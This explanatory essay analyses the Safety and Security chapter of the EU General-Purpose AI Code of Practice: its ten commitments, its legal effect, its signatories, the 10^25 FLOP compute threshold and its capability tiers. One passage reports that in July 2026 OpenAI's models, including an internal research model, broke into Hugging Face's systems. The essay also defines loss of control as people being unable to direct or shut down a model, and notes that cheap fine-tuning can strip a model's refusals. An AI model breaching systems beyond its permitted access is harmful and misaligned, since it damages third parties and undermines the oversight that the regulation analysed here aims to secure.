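# The Safety and Security Chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: Capability Tiers Combined with Standing Duties

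## What is the chapter, and what does it combine?

The Safety and Security chapter is one of three chapters in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It sets out one way for the companies behind the most advanced AI models to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The chapter addresses only providers of models with systemic risk, while the other two, on transparency and copyright, address all providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be integrated into many different systems. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

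### The rules behind the chapter

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and sorts them by use. It sets heavy duties for software that ranks job applicants, for example, and almost none for spam filters. A general-purpose model has no single use, so Articles 51 to 56 regulate the model itself and put the duties on its provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows these articles with the EU's July 2026 amendments.

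Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. A model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission and allows it to argue that its model is an exception. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to produce technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

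Article 55 is the one the chapter serves. It gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

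That is nearly all the law on the subject. Article 55 does not name a particular test, set a level at which a risk becomes too high, or define "adequate". A company that wanted to comply would have to guess at much of what compliance involves, and so would the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. To address this, Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that turn the duties into concrete measures.

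### Who wrote it

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code. The drafting process was launched in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states. According to the European Commission, the experts received over 1,600 written submissions and the results of 40 workshops across three rounds of consultation. Euronews (2024) reported that about a thousand people were due to attend the first online plenary on 30 September 2024.

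Four working groups began in October, and the experts presented a first draft on 14 November, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already combined the work of those three into a single safety and security section for providers of models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher and Turing Award winner, chaired the technical mitigation group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group. This division probably explains some of the chapter's shape, since some contributors were thinking about dangerous capabilities and others about company boards and reporting lines.

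The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025. It passed without a code, as EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, noted. The final text came ten weeks late, and the Commission had confirmed it as a compliance tool by 1 August, one day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. In a statement published with the text, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and still judged the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. (They were less content with the arrangements around it, and asked the Commission for a regular updating mechanism and many more staff.)

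### The ten commitments

The chapter has ten commitments, nearly all with detailed measures. The table condenses the wording in the *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online edition of the Code from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. A "signatory" is a provider that has signed the chapter and relies on it to show compliance. The right-hand column is an interpretation of what makes each commitment apply.

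| | Commitment | What the signatory undertakes | What makes it bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a document on how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risk across its models (the Framework) | Having a covered model |
| 2 | Risk identification | Work out which systemic risks a model poses, and develop scenarios for each | Having a covered model |
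| 3 | Risk analysis | Test the model, model and estimate each risk, and monitor after release | Having a covered model |
| 4 | Risk acceptance | Set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead only if the model meets them | The model's capabilities, measured against tiers |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Apply safeguards that keep the risks acceptable | The level of risk, and so largely the tier |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft, leaks and unauthorised access | Having a covered model, with protection that may grow as capabilities do |
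| 7 | Model Reports | Justify to the AI Office, model by model, why the risks are acceptable | Placing a covered model on the market |
| 8 | Responsibility | Assign responsibility for systemic risk inside the company, with resources to match | Having a covered model |
| 9 | Serious incidents | Track, document and report them | Having a covered model |
| 10 | Documentation | Keep records, and publish summaries where necessary | Having a covered model |

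Only Commitments 4 and 5 depend mainly on how capable or dangerous a particular model is. Most of the others apply as soon as a company has a model that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk.

### What signing does in law

Signing the Code creates no new legal duties. The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet those they already have under the Act. Article 55 of the Act binds a provider whether or not it signs, and a signatory may withdraw its signature at any time. *From Code to Compliance*, published by the think tank interface, calls the Code a "binding legal framework", but that phrase fits the Act better.

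Signing the Code gives providers of models with systemic risk an accepted way to show compliance. Article 55(2), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, lets them rely on codes of practice to demonstrate that they meet their duties "until a harmonised standard is published". The next sentence of Article 55(2) grants a "presumption of conformity" to providers that comply with European harmonised standards, which are technical standards adopted at the Commission's request, to the extent that the standards cover the duties. In EU product law, such a presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which must treat the product as compliant unless it can show otherwise. The Act does not give this presumption to signatories of the Code, although commentators often credit them with it.

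Article 53(4) makes the same distinction for the duties that all providers of general-purpose models share. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, shows that the distinction remained after that month's amendments.

The Code's stated objectives include guiding providers in demonstrating compliance, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence" of it. The AI Office could therefore in principle accept that a signatory had carried out every measure in the chapter and still find a breach of Article 55. Conversely, a signatory that missed a measure would have broken a commitment, but it would probably have broken the law only if it also failed to meet the underlying legal duty. It could try to show that it had met that duty some other way.

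Both articles require alternative proof from providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", and a company could find some support in the Act for arguing that the Code has not been approved. The Act as adopted in 2024 let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal instrument that would give the code general validity across the EU. The Commission's page about the Code describes a less formal step, in which the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool. The Commission treats that assessment as sufficient for providers to rely on the Code, and the first sentence of Article 55(2) does not require more.

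The practical benefits of signing are administrative. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and it promises to trust them more because they are open about what they do. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits may matter a lot to a company with a release schedule, but they depend on how the regulator intends to behave, and a court would not be bound to reason the same way.

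The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated version, so signing the 2025 text does not commit a company to later versions.

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. An earlier version of the list on the Commission's site had 28 names. Eight of those, all little-known firms, no longer appear.

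Providers may sign the chapter even if they have no model with systemic risk and no plans for one. The Commission expects these providers to specify which of their models they will bring under it. A company's signature therefore does not mean that the chapter applies to its models, and fewer than 21 signatories have a duty under Article 55.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, a choice it announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has the same status as any other signatory under this chapter, but has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

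Meta refused the Code outright. The lawyer Khayat dates the announcement to 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, and Meta is still not on the Commission's list. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on it either. Meta did accept a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, in the summer of 2026, as De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

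Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt these companies from the Act. A non-signatory that provides a model with systemic risk must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, and suggests a gap analysis comparing them with the measures in the Code. The Commission also warns that such providers may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

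The gap analysis extends the chapter's influence beyond its signatories. If a company that rejected the Code has to justify its practices by comparing them with the Code, the chapter becomes the standard for all providers, whether or not they signed. But the gap analysis is a suggestion, and a provider could argue its case directly from Article 55.

### Two approaches in one text

The chapter draws on two ways of regulating AI that grew up separately and ask for different kinds of proof.

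One of the approaches the chapter combines is the capability-threshold policy, which AI companies developed for themselves. Under such a policy, defined safeguards become due when a model reaches a defined dangerous capability. A prominent example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out a series of safety levels. The third level's safeguards included stronger protection against theft and tighter controls on what users could get from the model. They became due only when a model could give serious help to someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

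A company using such a policy has to prove that a dangerous capability is absent or, failing that, contained. Absence is hard to prove because a model that fails a test of weapons knowledge may lack the knowledge, or the testers may not have found the prompts, tools or extra training that would have brought it out. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it released the model with third-level safeguards as a precaution. Containment is also hard to prove, because a safeguard that has held against every attack so far may fail against the next one.

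The other approach is the property-list framework, which asks every covered system to have certain qualities whatever its capability level. The standard European example is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in April 2019. It has seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
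- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Recital 27 of the AI Act recalls all seven, as non-binding principles.

Here the company has to prove that a quality is present, and it can point to an audit, a published policy or a human reviewer with the power to intervene. But qualities like transparency and fairness come in degrees, with no obvious point at which a system has enough, and a company can produce many documents about accountability without holding anyone accountable. A list of this kind also gives little guidance on when to stop. A model could do respectably on all seven requirements and still be able to help with a pathogen, unless someone reads "safety" broadly enough to cover that risk.

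Commitments 1 and 4 contain the chapter's threshold approach. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, for four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Each signatory's Framework must also describe the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier. This is recognisably the structure of the company policies, but the chapter puts it in a document that the AI Office can read unredacted.

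The chapter combines capability tiers with standing duties, which apply to every covered model or provider whether or not a particular capability has appeared. Suppose a signatory has two models with systemic risk, one well below its first CBRN tier and the other past it. For both models, the company must assess the risks, report to the AI Office, assign responsibility for the risks and track serious incidents. For the second model, it must also apply the safeguards that its Framework attaches to that tier.

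The standing duties only partly match the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines. They fall mostly on the provider's conduct, while the guidelines deal largely with the qualities of the system. Accountability has a clear counterpart in Commitment 8, and transparency has partial ones in Commitments 7 and 10, though much of that transparency is towards the regulator. No commitment requires a model to be fair. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and a lack of explainability in an appendix on possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories have to consider these when they look for risks, but have no separate duty to eliminate them. The chapter borrows the form of the property-list approach, a set of demands that hold at every capability level, but only some of its content.

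All the duties are "standing" only for models classified under Article 51, and that classification is itself about capability. A provider with no such models has no obligations under Article 55.

The chapter can fairly be called a hybrid, though the word describes its structure and is not an official label. Its capability tiers and standing duties might make up for each other's gaps. Incident reports and outside scrutiny could catch a capability that the tests missed, and the tiers could give the documentation a definite claim to support, such as that a model falls below a given line or that its safeguards are enough above it. But the weaknesses of the two parts may also add up. The AI Office would then receive test results that cannot establish the absence of a capability, in reports that cannot establish what a company actually does. Which outcome is more likely depends on what evidence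 can verify each part of the chapter and whether the AI Office can obtain it.

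## Which models does the compute figure bring in?

Almost everything in the chapter depends on whether a model counts as one with systemic risk, and in practice companies decide this by whether its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The legal test in Article 51(1) is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Training compute is a proxy for these capabilities, which are harder to measure.

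### The legal test and the presumption

The test compares a model with the best models of its time, so the same model could have high-impact capabilities in 2024 and lack them in 2027. The European Commission adopts this reading in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, and expects the required level to change as capabilities grow. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

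A company planning a training run can hardly use such a test, because it would have to predict how its unbuilt model will compare with rivals' unbuilt models. Article 51 provides for benchmarks and indicators that would make the comparison more concrete. The Commission can add them through delegated acts, which it adopts itself unless the Parliament or the member states object. The guidelines predate any such act, and under them compute is the only number that triggers the presumption.

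Compute is a practical measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, and the result does not depend on which tests someone chooses to run. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but calls it the most suitable approach for now.

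The figure opens the door to the regime and does nothing else. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has the same status under Article 51 as one trained with fifty times more, and neither number puts a model in a risk tier. Tiers depend on what a model can do. (Training compute does reappear in the chapter as one possible trigger for interim tests during development.)

### Working out the figure

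For a standard language model, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make the prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

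Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data uses 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption does not apply. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

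The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so using the total parameter count would overstate their compute. A provider can instead estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

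A provider may use either method if it judges the result accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. This tolerance doesn't affect the 70-billion-parameter model, because another 30% would only raise its total to 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. But a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP has followed the guidelines even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The provider must still document its assumptions and keep monitoring its compute use during training.

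### What goes into the total

The sum above covers a single training run, but the Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Under the guidelines, a provider should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) |
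| Generating private synthetic training data, discarded samples included | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier weights (saved parameters) that the model starts from or merges | Training the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during training |
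| | Research that only taught the developers something, such as failed experiments |

If a company generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Low-precision operations count the same as high-precision ones, even though they take fewer computing resources.

The total can also grow after release. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. A provider that keeps improving a released model therefore adds to its total, and a model released below the threshold may cross it later.

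### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52* requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the requirement or of learning that it will. Companies allocate compute long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's compute before the large pre-training run and to notify it at that point if the estimate is above the threshold. They must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how they arrived at it. The Commission should therefore learn about a frontier model before anyone can test it.

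A provider that wants an exception submits its arguments with the notification. It can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts. The European Commission also strongly advises it to send details such as the architecture, the training techniques and the tools the model is likely to use. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so an exception should be easier to get for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26.

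In the Commission's view, a dangerous model is still a model with systemic risk even if it has safeguards such as good filters. Those safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. A signatory decides separately, at a later stage under its Framework, whether the risk is acceptable.

The duties still apply while a provider contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, Article 55 has applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a company with a strong case may have to do much of the work anyway.

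This fits oddly with a relative test. The provider makes its case when it notifies, which may be when its model is near the frontier, but two years later the model may be ordinary. If the Commission designated the model, Article 52 lets the provider ask for a reassessment after six months, but it has no matching procedure for a model that came in through the presumption and has since fallen behind.

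Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Publishing a model's weights under an open-source licence does not exempt a provider from the systemic-risk duties.

### Companies that did not train the model

Many firms take someone else's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a firm as the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

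For the 200-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. A firm that did this would itself have to notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55. The European Commission says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances", and according to the guidelines, few modifications currently reach the threshold.

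The one-third threshold could miss fine-tuning that makes a model less safe. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the original compute. That could be plenty to weaken the model's refusals if the fine-tuner has the weights and chooses data for that purpose. The threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could still argue that the systemic risk had changed significantly. But a firm that relies on the threshold would not regard itself as a provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

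The two thresholds can also leave a gap. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. But the second company has used less than a third of the original compute, and the first hasn't changed its model since release, so on the indicative figures alone, neither has to notify.

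A company can also become a provider without doing any training. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from the distribution and use of its model, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider.

### Capable models below the line

A proxy can include a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and missing a dangerous one is more worrying for safety. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques that increase a model's capabilities while saving training compute, which might let a developer avoid the extra duties. A better training method has the same effect, even when the developer doesn't intend to evade the law. If developers learn to reach last year's capabilities with a tenth of the compute, the presumption no longer covers a new model built that way to match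 last year's frontier model.

Distillation widens the gap because the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a company uses its 200-billion-parameter model to teach one with 8 billion parameters. Training the small model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the large model generated one trillion of those tokens privately, that adds about 4 × 10^23, since generating each token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for a prediction. The total is about 1.1 × 10^24, a ninth of the threshold. It excludes the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model, although the small model's abilities partly depend on that training. The reason for the exclusion is that, without it, nearly every small model distilled from a frontier model would be presumed to carry systemic risk, however weak it was.

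The training total also leaves out the compute a model uses after training. A model can do better by working through a problem at length, or by making many attempts and keeping the best, than by answering at once. Under the chapter's second recital, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, signatories should consider the computing resources available when a model runs, but this helps only with models that are already covered.

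Under Article 51(1)(a), a model carries systemic risk from the moment it has high-impact capabilities, even if its compute is below 10^25 FLOP. But nobody may notice such a model, because according to the guidelines the duty to notify currently arises only when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when a company becomes the provider of a modified model that already had high-impact capabilities. A company with a small but very capable model could therefore have duties under Article 55 without any clear signal that it has them.

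The Commission can also designate a model below the compute figure, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. Annex XIII lists the criteria. *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The European Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. These criteria would let it designate a distilled model that performs like a frontier one, or a less capable model with a very large audience. The provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision.

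Designation depends on the Commission noticing the model and deciding to act, and the alert system is new. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), a press release on the start of enforcement that August, reports that the Scientific Panel has 60 members and has only recently held its first meeting. A model could be on sale for some time before an alert arrives, and if its developer has published the weights, designating the model later cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

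### Ordinary models above the line

The opposite error is less dangerous and probably more common. The threshold stays the same while training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and a model that only just crosses the threshold is further behind the frontier each year.

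The number of models above the threshold has risen accordingly. In July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), only one model available in the EU had an officially reported figure above 10^25 FLOP: Inflection-2, from the US company Inflection AI. Outside estimates added a few more, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models were above the threshold by April 2025. It forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. These figures rest largely on estimates of undisclosed compute, and they are not a direct count of the models that the Act covers. For example, some models may never go on sale in the EU, and some providers may rebut the presumption.

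The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter saw this as a serious problem. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk obligations and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. They thought a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but they warned of estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years.

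Hundreds of models could come from fewer providers, since one company can release several a year. The assumption still matters because the drafters were writing for companies that could afford specialist test teams, outside evaluators and protection against well-resourced thieves. A mid-sized developer with one unremarkable model just over the compute threshold would face rules written for OpenAI or Google. The AI Office would also have to read a Model Report on that model, which would take time it could spend on a more dangerous one.

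The drafters proposed four remedies:

- updating the threshold
- giving providers a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption
- exploring thresholds based on something other than compute, including capabilities
- stating in the Commission's enforcement priorities that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier

Raising the compute threshold is the simplest option, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to move it to 10^26 FLOP with periodic reviews. This would reduce the number of models covered only temporarily, since the median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Each increase would also remove the presumption from more small but capable models, leaving more to be covered by designation. A capability threshold would be closer to Article 51's purpose, but companies would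 need agreed tests before they could know whether the Act covered them.

The guidelines, issued after the drafters' statement, partly provide the second remedy. They set out a procedure for contesting the presumption and confirm that a model must keep up with the most advanced models to have high-impact capabilities. But they set no deadline for decisions, so it is hard to call the procedure rapid.

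The compute figure is still 10^25 after the 2026 amendments to the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026. The Commission must amend the thresholds ("shall" in the text) when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. No delegated act doing so is publicly known as of early December 2026.

Official information about which models are covered is just as scarce. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No official list, count or confirmed designation is publicly known. The August press release mentions neither a designation nor a new threshold, although the Commission could have designated a model without announcing it.

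The group of providers still seems to be small. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from December 2024, describes the developers of such models as "a handful of companies". The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page about the start of enforcement in August 2026, says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Since only about two dozen companies have signed the chapter, and several of those have no model near the frontier, the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 may not yet be far off, though they worried more about the years ahead.

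### Lighter duties for models that add no new risk

The chapter partly addresses the large number of models above the compute figure. Appendix 2 lets a signatory treat a covered model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model whose risks the signatory already has reason to accept. The signatory compares the models separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation.

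The signatory first needs a "safe reference model". This is a model that either completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or went on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. In both cases, the signatory must know the model well enough and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Under the appendix, a signatory is presumed to know its own models well enough. It needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the parameters, for any other company's model.

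The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm
- the model scores no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, apart from a negligible margin of error
- no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk

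A model with small capability gains can still count as similar to its reference model if the gains do not materially increase risk. Risk could therefore rise gradually if each release is slightly more capable than the last and is compared only with its predecessor. The requirement that newer reference models must have completed the full assessment process should limit this, because a model that skipped parts of it on the basis of similarity would have trouble serving as the next reference.

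For a qualifying model, the signatory is excused from only a few duties. It need not bring in independent external evaluators for that risk or publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its Framework either. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

This suits a large company best. Google, for example, could compare a small new model with a stronger one that it has already assessed. A newcomer whose first covered model is far behind the frontier may have no reference model of its own and no access to a rival's confidential details. Yet the drafters had not expected to cover this kind of provider. The chapter's recitals foresee simpler ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply, but a firm that can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP may not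 count as small or medium-sized. In any case, Appendix 2 does not change a model's classification.

### Models that never leave the company

On a plain reading of two of the Act's definitions, its duties don't cover a very powerful model that a company keeps for its own researchers. The duties fall on providers, and a provider is someone who places a model on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

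Other parts of the law support the opposite reading. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A recital can help interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the articles lack, so this sentence has limited weight. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines, where its examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential to something the company supplies to third parties or that affects people's rights in the EU.

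The answer therefore depends on what the company does with the model. If it plans to sell the model later, internal use is part of the model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run. Signatories to the chapter agree to take account of models they are developing or using as well as those they sell. If the model runs behind a commercial service in the EU, the Commission's example covers it even though customers never use it directly. The hard case is a model used only for research, such as writing code and designing experiments for the company's next model.

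*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) describes an actual case of this from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

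Whether Article 55 covers a model that is never sold may depend on how "essential" is read. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^27 FLOP, distils it into a small one and sells only the small one. The small model can stay below 10^25 FLOP, because the large model's training does not count towards its total. The company would say that the large model is a research tool. The Commission could reply that the product would not exist without the large model, which would make that model essential to a service for third parties and bring it under Article 55. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle the question.

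## Which risks must be given tiers?

Once a model is covered, its provider has to decide which dangers to assess. Appendix 1 of the chapter sorts them into two classes. Every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks and define capability tiers for each:

- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop
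- loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: enabling someone to persuade, deceive or individually target large numbers of people, or a few powerful ones, in order to distort what they believe or do

A signatory may conclude that its model poses little danger of one of these kinds, but only after assessing it.

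The other class is open-ended and covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, a list taken from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The appendix, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lists examples including major accidents, discrimination, breaches of privacy, damage to the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Signatories must consider risks like these for each model, but they carry out a full analysis only of those they identify as systemic. Tiers are the default for these risks too, but a signatory can use other acceptance criteria if tiers don't suit a risk. It doesn't have that option for the four specified risks.

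### Following one concern through the process

Under Measure 2.1, signatories identify the other risks by listing those that could stem from the model and be systemic, analysing the nature and sources of each, and then deciding which ones the model poses. Appendix 1.2.1 gives three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, all taken from the Act.

Suppose a model gives lower ratings to job applications written in a minority dialect, and several firms build it into recruitment software. The table shows this bias at each step of the process. The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the chapter contains no worked examples.

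| Stage | Question for the signatory | Discriminatory bias |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the list | Could the risk stem from the model and be systemic? | Goes on the list, because non-discrimination is among the examples |
| Sources | What about the model or its use could give rise to the risk? | Passes, because the appendix names "discriminatory bias" as a possible source |
| Essential characteristic: specificity | Is the risk specific to high-impact capabilities? | Doubtful, because much weaker models are biased too |
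| Essential characteristic: impact | Does it have a significant impact on the EU market? | Probably passes if many employers use the software |
| Essential characteristic: spread | Can the impact propagate at scale across the value chain? | Passes, because every product built on the model can inherit the bias |
| Decision | Is this a systemic risk of this model? | Depends on how the signatory reads "specific" |

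The outcome probably depends on the doubtful row. There is some evidence that this kind of bias grows with capability. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), cites research on African American English. In that research, larger models understood the dialect better and could also be more prejudiced against its speakers.

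A signatory could accept the dialect research and still leave bias off its final list. The appendix separately lists "contributing" characteristics, one of which is that a risk increases with a model's capabilities. That characteristic would add little if such an increase were enough to make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The chapter never states outright that a risk must have all three essential characteristics, but "essential" is hard to read any other way.

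The AI Office has some influence over which risks signatories list, because they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, as well as serious incidents and near misses. If the AI Office published findings on dialect bias in recruitment, signatories would have to consider them but could still reach their own conclusion.

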